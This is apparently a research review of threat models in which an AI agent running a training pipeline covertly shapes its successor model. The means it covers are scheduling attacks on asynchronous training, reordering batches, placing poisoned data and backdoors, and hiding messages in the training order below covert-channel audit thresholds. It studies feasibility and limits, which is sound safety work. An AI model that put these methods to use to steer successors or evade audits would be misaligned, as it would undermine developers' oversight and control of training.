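Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider a customer who trains a model on a cloud company's computers without trusting the company. The training runs inside an enclave, a part of memory that the processor protects even from the computer's operating system. The hardware also verifies that the right program starts with the right data. The operating system cannot alter the examples, the code or the weights, but it still decides when each worker runs.

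The simplest attack uses the learning rate. In these runs it started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001 in two stages, and each worker kept its own copy of the current value. If the operating system pauses a worker early and resumes it at the end, the worker applies an update scaled by the old rate, which is a hundred times the rate the other workers are using. A few such updates could undo everything a ResNet-18 image classifier had learned about CIFAR-10, even after it had reached more than 90 percent accuracy.

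An agent that chooses the order of batches in synchronous training cannot do this, because the last batches, whose effects have the least time to fade, also get the smallest learning rates.

The second attack pushes the model towards one label by using random batches that happen to contain many pictures from that class. With 64 pictures per batch and ten equally common classes, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected one or two batches in 200 epochs to have at least 30 percent of their pictures from a given class. The operating system can recognise such a batch from a public shuffle seed or from the memory the worker uses. It pauses the worker holding the batch and releases that worker at the end.

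The table gives the settings the team considered practical. Each label's result is an average over ten runs. An unattacked model would choose each label about 10 percent of the time.

| Workers paused | Batch size | Target label's share of the paused batch | How often the model chose the target (range over three labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40% | 23–37% |
| 2 | 64 | 30% | 26–37% |
| 4 | 128 | 20% | 11–17% |

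So scheduling alone, with batches from the ordinary shuffle, gave the model a bias that the attacker had chosen. But the bias was crude enough for a routine accuracy test to catch. A model that gives one label to 37 percent of the pictures, when only 10 percent should have it, must get at least 27 percent of all the pictures wrong. By contrast, the backdoors that Shumailov and colleagues produced by selecting images hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The attacker's control was also limited, because the results became unpredictable when more than half the pictures in the paused batches had the same label.

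A third attack relies only on stale weights, without the old learning rate. Large numbers of late updates from ordinary batches made no noticeable difference to a trained model, presumably because they pointed in different directions and cancelled out. Late updates from batches skewed towards the same label did add up, but each was small, so this attack needed far more workers. Some tests used as many as 1,000.

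Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrated the two halves of the attack separately. On a machine with a real enclave, their operating system could spot a lopsided batch and hold back the worker, but this prototype did not train a full network. They got the accuracy figures from ordinary training software, by loading a trained model and making the late updates directly in code. The attacks have to come at the end of the run, because a model that keeps training normally can recover.

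### Partial defences

If workers wait for one another at the end of every epoch, none can carry an old learning rate into the last stage. Keeping the rate on a central server has the same effect, since pausing that server stops the whole run. Neither measure blocks the attack that uses only stale weights.

Some systems restart a worker once the others have made a set number of updates without it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that restarting does not refresh the worker's learning rate, and that it helps against stale weights only if the update limit is lower than the number of paused workers.

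Other defences assume that some workers are faulty or malicious and try to limit their effect. Many of them assume a maximum number of bad workers, but an operating system can pause every worker. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) counts updates instead of workers, because faster workers send more updates and so have more influence. It assumes that fewer than half of the updates are malicious. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) limits workers that flood the system by sharply shrinking the step size when updates keep arriving from the same source. That would do little against a worker that sends a single harmful update very late.

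Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues concluded that existing defences did not stop all of their attacks. Making every step wait for every worker would stop them all, but it would also cause the slowdown that asynchronous training is meant to avoid.

### Which training waits today

Large pretraining runs mostly synchronize their chips, so these attacks do not apply to them directly, but that could change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) proposes splitting a run into independent learners coordinated by a lightweight central program, which would make better use of hardware that often fails. The paper predicts that such training will become necessary as runs spread over distant sites.

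Reinforcement learning has already moved further toward asynchronous training. The model has to write answers before it can learn from them, and some answers take far longer than others. During the training of a search agent for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), about 5 percent of the samples took up roughly 80 percent of the resources used for generation. A synchronous step leaves most of the chips idle while the last few answers finish. An asynchronous system keeps writing answers while a separate process updates the weights.

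Asynchronous training averaged 26 seconds per step, compared with 97 for synchronous training, in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ByteDance. In late 2025, *Seer* (2025) still reported that many practitioners preferred synchronous training for its stability. By September 2026, *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) described asynchronous training as the standard way to scale up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says the company now uses it for nearly all of its reinforcement learning.

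In these systems, delays usually affect the answer rather than the gradient. The trainer computes the gradient when it uses the answer, from the current weights and at the current learning rate. The most damaging trick in *Game of Threads*, which applies an old learning rate at the end of training, therefore does not carry over to them.

Clock time can also affect which batch an answer joins, how stale the answer is by then, and whether the system uses it at all. It can change the answer's wording too. DeepSeek's system interrupts unfinished answers as soon as it has enough finished ones for a training step, then has the updated model continue each one from the token where it stopped. How quickly the other answers finish therefore determines which version of the model writes the rest of an interrupted answer.

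### How much lateness training tolerates

Li and colleagues divide an answer's staleness into two parts. If version v of the model wrote the answer, the trainer had reached version c when the answer was finished, and the trainer uses it at version j, then

j − v = (c − v) + (j − c)

An answer falls behind the latest version while the model writes it and then while it waits in a queue. An answer begun at version 100, finished at version 103 and used at version 108 is eight versions old, and five of those come from waiting.

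In their tests, allowing more staleness slowed early learning. Over the first 300 updates, the best average score on six sets of competition mathematics problems was 41.07 percent for synchronous training and 36.34 percent for asynchronous training without a filter. For a smaller model that could run code as it worked, the scores were 45.06 percent for synchronous training and 29.24 percent for unfiltered asynchronous training. Filtering out some of the stale answers closed both gaps.

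Reports differ widely on how much staleness is safe. *Step 3.5 Flash* found training stable at about 20 steps. In *GAC* (2026), the common method GRPO collapsed at 32 but stayed stable with a correction. Zhao and colleagues report stability at 50 with a different correction. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses lags of about 4 to 8.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*: the effect of staleness depends on the learning rate. They varied how many updates passed before the program that writes answers received new weights. At a learning rate of 0.0000002, two small Llama models trained stably when new weights arrived every 8 updates, but when the weights arrived every 16, the reward dropped abruptly after about 160 updates. Halving the learning rate kept training stable at 16 updates, but not at 32. They ran most settings only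 once, though repeats of some settings gave the same collapse times.

An agent that controlled only how often the weights were copied could therefore ruin such a run, but this would produce a broken model rather than one with a disposition the agent preferred.

### Short answers finish first

If the trainer takes answers in the order they finish, the first batches contain mostly short ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes this bias and measures against it, including discarding some of the early short answers so that the model does not learn to be too brief. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model could also learn a false link between length and reward. The system it describes generates a stock of answers before training begins, sorts them by length and draws each batch from the whole range of lengths.

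Harder problems often need longer answers, so favoring fast answers can also favor easy problems. For this reason, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes systems that start more answers than they need and train on the first to finish. The harder problems pile up and arrive later, so the difficulty of the data rises and falls during the run. ERNIE's remedy is to keep the data in order, so each step can use only the group of data assigned to it at the start.

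A limit on staleness can add to the bias, because long answers go stale while the model is still writing them. When Li and colleagues discarded the stalest answers, the model earned higher rewards late in training than under synchronous training but scored lower on the test problems. They suggest that the filter partly shifted the training data towards easier problems.

*DORA* (2026) found a related pattern. Answers that were one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh ones. The older answers also seemed worse, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to equally hard problems. That is good evidence that slight staleness did not make the answers worse, but it does not measure what a model learns from them.

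*VenusRL* (2026) deliberately favours answers that it predicts will be short, but argues that long ones are only postponed, which would avoid a lasting bias. Its system limits how many answers can be in progress and gives top priority to any that are about to become too old to use. In two asynchronous runs in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), each task's number of training steps stayed within two of the median, so fast tasks did not crowd out slow ones. A well-designed queue can apparently keep the totals balanced, but the order of training still depends on speed.

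### From delay to disposition

Staleness limits can cause delayed answers to be discarded. The Solar Open 2 system drops an answer entirely if too little of it comes from recent versions of the model. An agent that sent one category of prompts to slow machines could in principle remove many of the answers in that category without permission to edit any data. VenusRL's rule for answers about to expire would make that harder.

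Even so, a delay does not change an answer's score, and those scores determine which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose the developers reward the successor for admitting mistakes, and the agent holds back the prompts that test this. The successor would get less practice at admitting mistakes, but nothing would reward it for hiding them. Delays therefore seem better suited to weakening a disposition the developers wanted than to adding one they did not. A habit of brevity is an exception, because an answer's length affects when it arrives.

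Experiments have shown that timing can damage a model, push an image classifier towards one of ten labels, and skew training data towards short answers, but not that timing alone can give a language model a complex disposition, such as loyalty to an earlier system.

An agent could influence the timing by changing queue rules, which are ordinary settings, without attacking an operating system. *Maco-RL* (2026) used the oldest finished answers first in one configuration and those from the newest model version first in another, and *LoongSage* (2026) offers three policies for managing the queue. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports that the company's M2.7 model already debugs code and changes settings in its own training loop, handling 30 to 50 percent of the team's daily work on new iterations, while people review the major decisions. An agent asked to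 make such a run faster would have an ordinary engineering reason to change the queue.

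## What traces of training order remain in language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the order in which a language model reads its training data can be recovered from the finished model and can change its behaviour. To pass on a disposition through order alone, an agent would need a particular sequence to reliably produce the tendency it wants, and none of the studies shows this. Order may be recoverable from a model whose behaviour it hardly affects, and it may change behaviour in ways that nobody can choose.

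### Later text is slightly more likely

Language models tend to memorise recent examples better than old ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to test whether one model descends from another. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing show beneath the new text.)

The test requires a log of the order in which the original model read its training data. The investigator samples short sequences from the log, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and computes the rank correlation between probability and training step. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In a descendant of the original model, later sequences should rank slightly higher in probability.

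Some text is much easier to predict than other text, regardless of when the model read it, and this variation can hide the effect of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore compare each probability with the one from an independently trained reference model. In one test, they used 20 million tokens to examine a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Without a reference model, they found no clear correlation (p = 0.21). With a reference model of the same size, trained on nearly the same text in a different order, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if the suspect model had nothing to do with the logged order.

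The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Their squares give the share of the variation in rank associated with training order, which is at most 1 percent. The test can still provide strong evidence because it uses so many sequences. With n unrelated sequences, chance typically moves the correlation away from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million sequences. A correlation of 0.01 would then be ten times the typical chance variation, but with only 10,000 sequences it would be about the size expected by chance.

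Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, for traces of the original training order. Their abstract reports p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although the detailed results contain seven exceptions. Three of these were OLMo models with p-values still below 10⁻⁴. The other four were Pythia models with about 1.4 billion weights, and two of them showed no sign of the original order. Fine-tuning can therefore hide the trace, but it also made three of these four models much worse at predicting pretraining text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models.

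The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its probabilities matched the order of the dataset with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Why fine-tuning leaves the trace in place

When pretraining ends, the effects of the last examples have had the least time to fade. Fine-tuning on different text may then change the probability the model assigns to every pretraining example. But there is no particular reason for these changes to favour early examples over late ones, and fine-tuning is usually short compared with pretraining, so much of the examples' original ranking by probability can survive.

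The trace can also survive much longer training. In each case below, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a model for traces of the order in which it had seen training data well before pretraining ended.

| Model | Further training | Tokens used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 70,000 steps | 2.6 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
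| OLMo 1.7, 7 billion | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | below 10⁻⁴ |

The p-values make chance a very poor explanation, but they do not measure how much of the trace remained, because the tests used different amounts of text. In small models trained for ten epochs with a new shuffle each time, the researchers could still detect the orders of many, but not all, earlier epochs.

Order can also leave a trace in the text a model writes. The Allen Institute for AI had trained three copies of an OLMo 2 model on the same final 50 billion tokens, about 1 percent of pretraining, each in a different random order. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text from one copy and tested whether that copy assigned it unusually high probability compared with the other two. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014 for models with 7 billion weights, though it varied widely between trials. Reshuffling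 the data therefore changed the model's writing enough for a statistical test to detect, but it also changed which examples shared a batch, so order alone may not explain the result. A detectable difference in word probabilities also doesn't show that the models differ in preferences or loyalties.

These results support the claim that training order can be read from a model, at least by someone with the log. The original orders were random, so they contained no message. In principle, an agent could choose between one order and its reverse, and an outside reader might then infer the choice from the sign of the correlation, whether or not the successor's dispositions changed.

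### A sense of recency inside the model

The successor has no training log, but its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input) may contain a rough substitute. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an invented alias so the model could not recognise anyone from pretraining. They divided the people into six similar groups and trained the model on one group after another, for five epochs each.

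After training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model questions it had not trained on, such as what an alias meant, and averaged its activations for each of the six groups. When projected onto a suitable plane, the averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel, even though each run used different aliases. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model's activations already contained this direction.

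Because averages can line up even when the groups overlap heavily, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which group an alias came from. On aliases they had not seen, the probes distinguished the first group from the sixth more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was about 80 percent with more natural aliases and more varied sentences.

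The direction mostly tracks how recently the model trained on something. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old group again, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line. But training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average that way, so the direction partly reflects the amount of training. After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, but probes could still tell the first from the sixth about 63 percent of the time, which recency doesn't explain. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence didn't account for most of the effect either.

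In a simpler version with two stages, the researchers fine-tuned the model itself to say which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore use this information in its own computations, although the experiment does not show that a model does so without being taught.

The signal is also coarse. Each of the six stages lasted about 400 steps and covered its own set of people. In another test with two stages, every person appeared in both, and only the questions about them differed. Probes then identified a training question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and even that signal disappeared after mixed training. An agent rearranging well-mixed batches would be closer to this weaker case. The activations preserve roughly how recently a subject came up, and a successor could have that information without acquiring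 any preference about the subject.

### Poisoned examples at the start or the end

Training order changes behaviour much more visibly when some examples teach something unusual. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, and found that 250 were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A smaller set of experiments also varied where in training the malicious examples appeared.

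Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests, except when a trigger phrase followed the request. They placed the poisoned examples at random throughout the run, near the beginning, or near the end. With a constant learning rate, spreading the examples out was the most effective way to create the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, but putting them at the beginning mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, it had almost disappeared.

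When the learning rate declined steadily during the run, poisoned data at the end mostly failed as well, because the last steps were too small for the model to learn the backdoor.

Moving the poisoned examples from the beginning to the end is close to pure reordering, since they stay together in both cases. The agent with 1,000 batches could also work at this scale, because Souly and colleagues used 32 examples per batch, so a run of 10,000 examples took only about 313 steps. If the agent's batches made up a fine-tuning run and some of them taught a distinctive behaviour, the order of the batches could plausibly determine whether the behaviour lasted.

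Neither position was reliably better than spreading the examples randomly. An agent trying to strengthen the backdoor would have gained nothing from either, because p₁ would not have exceeded p₀. An agent trying to weaken a behaviour that the developers wanted would have had more success. In both cases the behaviour came from the content of the examples.

Souly and colleagues found that twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, which complicates the idea that late examples have the advantage. They suggest that the clean training that came first made the backdoor harder to learn, and describe this as path dependence, meaning that the effect of an example depends on the model's earlier training. They do not have a good explanation for it.

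The position of the poisoned data in training mattered less when the same researchers planted a different backdoor during pretraining, which made the model switch from English to German. They took copies of a Pythia model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained them all at the same learning rate. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. Further pretraining of the last copy on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly, but later training designed to remove the behaviour reduced it almost to zero.

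### When safety data enters training

Developers want to know whether safety training works better early or late. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The models began with ordinary text that a filter had classified as safe. The researchers then added rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals, starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, or not at all.

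With ordinary text generation, starting 20 or 60 percent of the way through training gave the safest models before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 percent was best. But starting at the beginning worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content. Which schedule looks best could therefore depend on how people use the finished model.

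Models that started on safety data earlier also received more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. This result still does not separate timing from amount, because a moderate amount of safety data could be best regardless of when training introduces it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, the model chooses whether to make its successor faithful to the developers' goals or to its own. In models that had not yet been post-trained, documents spread throughout training reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on questions related to the documents.

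Adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in the final 1 percent of training before post-training, changed these choices even more. But after post-training, the model that had received them throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model that received them only at the end. The late versions also used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, the results suggest that a small amount of late material can have much of the effect of a larger amount spread throughout training.

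When documents about AI systems behaving badly were spread throughout training, the post-trained model was less misaligned than one trained without them. Adding such documents late in training increased misalignment, and the increase lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an agent could not safely assume that a document about some behaviour would encourage that behaviour wherever it appeared in the run.

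Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, largely solved the problem of unequal amounts of training data. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the values they wanted the models to have, and had another model use it to write short first-person comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage. Both learned from the same tokens, although the late model also reread the annotated documents as context for the comments.

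With 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, the early model chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the late model. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the difference in risky choices was about 4 points. Early placement gave no advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and the late model did as well or better.

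This is strong evidence that placement can change a disposition, though it rests on one training configuration at each scale. The compared runs also differed in the mix of examples in each batch and in the learning rate at which the model read the comments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. The researchers wrote the values down rather than creating them by rearranging neutral text, and placement affected how well the model took them up. Even subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from seemingly unrelated text, depends on what that text contains.

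Later training also affects whether the effect of placement lasts. The early model's advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples matched the style of the comments. It weakened but persisted after Minder and colleagues trained the models further on chemistry. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether midtraining effects last. One earlier study found that they could survive reinforcement learning, while another found that they tended to disappear when post-training focused on reasoning.

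At the scale of the smaller Olmo 3 model, the agent with 1,000 batches could move a batch by at most about 4 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues tested a much larger change, comparing comments spread over 500 billion tokens with comments held back until the final stage. An agent allowed to move data between stages could make changes of that size, but it would still be strengthening or weakening something the text already taught.

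## How many bits an ordering can carry

An agent that can put 1,000 sealed batches in any order can record up to about 8,529 bits in that order, or about a thousand characters of text at eight bits per character. This figure limits how much of a message anyone could read from the order in the training log, and how much could reach the successor's weights through the order. It is a much poorer guide to how far the successor's behaviour could change.

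### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Limits of this kind come from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a choice before learning it. If X stands for the choice and option x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Eight equally likely options give 3 bits of entropy. Two options with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent give only 0.47 bits, because the observer could usually guess which one was chosen. For a given number of options, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of that number.

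A channel turns the sender's choice X into something the receiver observes, Y. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the receiver's average remaining uncertainty about X after observing Y. If the sender picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and noise reverses one bit in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so each use of the channel conveys 0.53 bits.

The sender can also use some signals more often than others. Capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can achieve. Shannon proved that suitable codes can carry long messages with as few errors as the parties want at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it.

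Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), applied this idea to covert channels. One example is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, and three users: X, Y and Z. Any of them can flip the state. X tries to signal to Y by flipping it or leaving it alone, while Z flips it for unrelated reasons. Y sees only the current state. If q is the probability that everyone except X makes an even number of flips, the capacity per observation is

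C = 1 − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities q and 1 − q. If Y knows what Z did, X can send a full bit. If Z is equally likely to make an odd or an even number of flips, the capacity is zero, because Y sees each state half the time whatever X does.

Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, whereas capacity measures how much information can flow. Millen proves that if X does not interfere with Y, and X acts independently of the other users, no information flows from X to Y. The converse does not hold, since the machine can have zero capacity and still fail the noninterference test because a flip by X always changes the state. Training would almost certainly fail that test too, and we would still not know how much an agent could convey.

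In training, the random starting weights play a part similar to Z's flips. Someone who knows the seed can correct for their effect, and may learn more about the order from the finished weights than someone who does not. The shares p₀ and p₁ are averages over fresh starting weights, so they measure the order's effect without that correction.

### Counting the available orders

N batches can be ordered in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 ways, so the entropy of the order is at most log₂ N! bits. For 1,000 batches this is 8,529 bits, or about 8.5 per batch. For a million batches it is about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 per batch, because each batch has more possible positions.

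An agent in a real pipeline may have less freedom. In *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels*, Chakinala, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues counted the orders available to a restricted sender who hides messages in the sequence of internet packets. A sender with a buffer that holds up to k items, any of which can be released next, can put N items in k! × k^(N−k) different orders. Many data loaders shuffle streamed training data in much the same way. The paper also covers senders who can move each item only a limited distance from its original place.

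The table applies their formulas to 1,000 batches and adds some other restrictions.

| What the agent can choose | Number of orders | Most bits the order can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 1000! | 8,529 |
| Any order a 10-batch buffer can produce | 10! × 10⁹⁹⁰ | 3,310 |
| Any order that moves each batch at most 10 places | No exact figure | Between 2,294 and 3,118 |
| Any order that moves each batch at most one place | A Fibonacci number | 694 |
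| The order of 20 sources, each with a fixed internal order | 20! | 61 |
| A 32-bit shuffle seed | At most 2³² | 32 |
| One order or its reverse | 2 | 1 |

The number of bits can be a misleading guide to how much the agent can rearrange. If each batch can move at most ten places, the agent keeps more than a quarter of the bits. But two batches that start 20 or more places apart can never reverse their order, so the agent can reverse fewer than 4 percent of the 499,500 pairs. When steps are small, the order's effect on the weights depends on which batch comes first in each pair. A 32-bit seed carries about a hundredth as many bits as the ten-place rule allows, yet two seeds typically give orders that disagree on about half of all pairs.

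### Capacity per unit of time

Some signals take longer to send than others. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?*, give the capacity of such a channel as

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the mean time per use. The maximum is again over how often the sender uses each signal. Using a slow signal more often can increase the information per use but reduce the information per second.

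Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, describe a processor that alternates between jobs from two programs, a sender and a receiver. Each job takes one unit of time, so the receiver waits one unit if the sender submits nothing and two if the sender submits a job. Using both waits equally often gives 1 bit per 1.5 units, or 0.667 bits per unit. Using the short wait about 62 percent of the time gives 0.96 bits per 1.38 units, or 0.694 bits per unit, which is the channel's capacity. The exact value is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. If a third program sometimes submits jobs, it lowers the capacity by turning some short waits into long ones.

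The same number applies to an agent that can move each batch at most one place. A batch that stays put fills one position in the sequence and a swapped pair fills two, so the counting is the same as for signals that last one or two units. Under that rule, 1,000 batches can carry about 694 bits.

*Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) gives the best-known result on timing alone. The sender decides when to submit jobs to a queue with one server, and the receiver sees when each job finishes. Each job takes a random time, which adds noise to the signal. If these times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a job's chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already run, the capacity is 1/e nats (about 0.53 bits) per mean service time.

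The factor 1/e comes from a trade-off. If the server can complete μ jobs per second and the sender submits λ per second, the capacity at that rate is

C(λ) = λ ln(μ/λ)

nats per second. Submitting more jobs gives the sender more signals, but the jobs then wait behind one another more often, which hides when they arrived. The best rate is λ = μ/e, which keeps the server busy about 37 percent of the time and gives a capacity of μ/e. Sundaresan (2000), in *Point Process Channel and Capacity of The Exponential Server Queue*, found a simpler proof of the same figure. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, add that two senders sharing the queue cannot raise their combined total above it by cooperating.

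For a defender, 0.53 bits is the minimum, because Anantharam and Verdú show that exponential service times give the lowest capacity of any service times with the same mean. If every job took exactly the same time and both parties had perfect clocks, the capacity would be unlimited. Seeing when earlier jobs finished can also help the sender, and an agent running a pipeline can usually see this. This feedback does not raise the capacity when service times are exponential, but Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, prove that it does in some other cases, such as when service times are spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

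If job durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten seconds, the queue can carry at most 0.053 bits per second, or about 413,000 bits over a 90-day run. Someone watching the queue could receive that much, but the successor would receive none of it in synchronous training. We can't infer from the queue's capacity how much the successor would absorb in asynchronous training.

### From the order to the weights

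Suppose the agent encodes a message M in the order O, and training produces the weights W. If the message can affect the weights only through the order, then

I(M;W) ≤ I(M;O) ≤ log₂ 1000! ≈ 8,529 bits

No calculation on the order can add information about the message (the data-processing inequality), so the weights contain at most 8,529 bits of the agent's message, although they contain much more information from the text. This limit does not hold if the agent can also signal in another way, such as by choosing when to stop the run.

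The weights may hold far less of the message than the ordering did. If the loss had no curvature and the learning rate were constant, none of the 8,529 bits would remain in the weights, apart from rounding effects.

Nearly all of the bits in an ordering might survive in the trained weights. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion weights, which at 16 bits each have room for 112 billion bits, and different orders generally give slightly different weights. Someone with the batches, the seed and the software could in principle train a model in every possible order and see which one matched. But 1,000 batches have 1000! possible orders, so information in the weights may still be impossible to extract in practice.

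Even information that is easy to extract may have almost no effect on behaviour. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model with a single weight θ, which starts at 0. The model trains on one special example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and on ordinary examples labelled 0. The loss on each example is (θ − label)²/2.

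With 99 ordinary examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends at 0.1 or −0.1 if the special example comes last. If it comes first, the next 99 steps each multiply its effect by 0.9, and the weight ends at about 0.000003 or −0.000003. The sign reveals the label in both cases, so the weight holds exactly one bit about it. But the model's prediction is more than 30,000 times larger in magnitude when the special example comes last.

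This result depends on exact arithmetic. If a program saves the final weight to seven decimal places, the weight rounds to zero once 138 ordinary steps have followed the special example, and the bit is lost. Rosati and colleagues note that rounding or noise would make this a different channel.

Another experiment tested how the position of data in training affects a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The model was trained on a fixed amount of data for a target task, placed at different points in a stream of other training, and later retrained on the task. It tended to relearn the task faster when the target data had come later. The experiment did not measure the information in this model's weights, so it supports the effect on behaviour but does not show that the information stayed constant.

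### Short messages and slow channels

Capacity describes long use, so it can badly understate the danger of a short message. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that slows down. The first bit takes one tick, a tick being the unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which approaches zero as n grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet four bits get through without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks. Twenty bits would take more than a million ticks, but a sender with only four bits to send has no reason to care.

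Another of their channels carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is also zero. A training run is somewhat like this, because the agent arranges its 1,000 batches once and the successor trains on them once, so there is no long series of uses to average over.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed the small message criterion as a supplement to capacity. Under this criterion, system designers decide what they will tolerate based on the length of a message, the time it takes to send and the accuracy with which it arrives. Moskowitz and Kang argued that the pump, a buffering device they had designed, also made short messages difficult to send.

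In the running example, the length can be a single bit and the time a single training run. For the accuracy, suppose 10 percent of successors have the disposition under random orders and 30 percent have it under the agent's order. An observer sees a successor that is equally likely to come from either group and guesses "agent's order" if it has the disposition. The guess is right with probability

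½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2 = 0.6

compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. That is poor accuracy for a message, but the disposition has become three times as common.

Official limits on covert channels have usually concerned rates. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems (the Orange Book), treats more than 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since closing them could be expensive and slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to audit any channel that might carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

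A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so a channel at the limit of 1 bit per second could carry about 7.8 million bits, more than 900 times what the ordering of 1,000 batches can carry. A channel just slow enough to escape auditing could still carry about 780,000 bits.

The same message can also fall above or below a rate limit depending on how quickly training gets through the agent's batches. If a million batches fill the 90 days, each takes about 7.8 seconds, and the agent's 1,000 take a little over two hours. Their order could then carry 8,529 bits at about 1.1 bits per second, just above the limit. If the 1,000 batches were instead spread over the whole 90 days, the rate for the same 8,529 bits would be about 0.001 bits per second, low enough to need no auditing.

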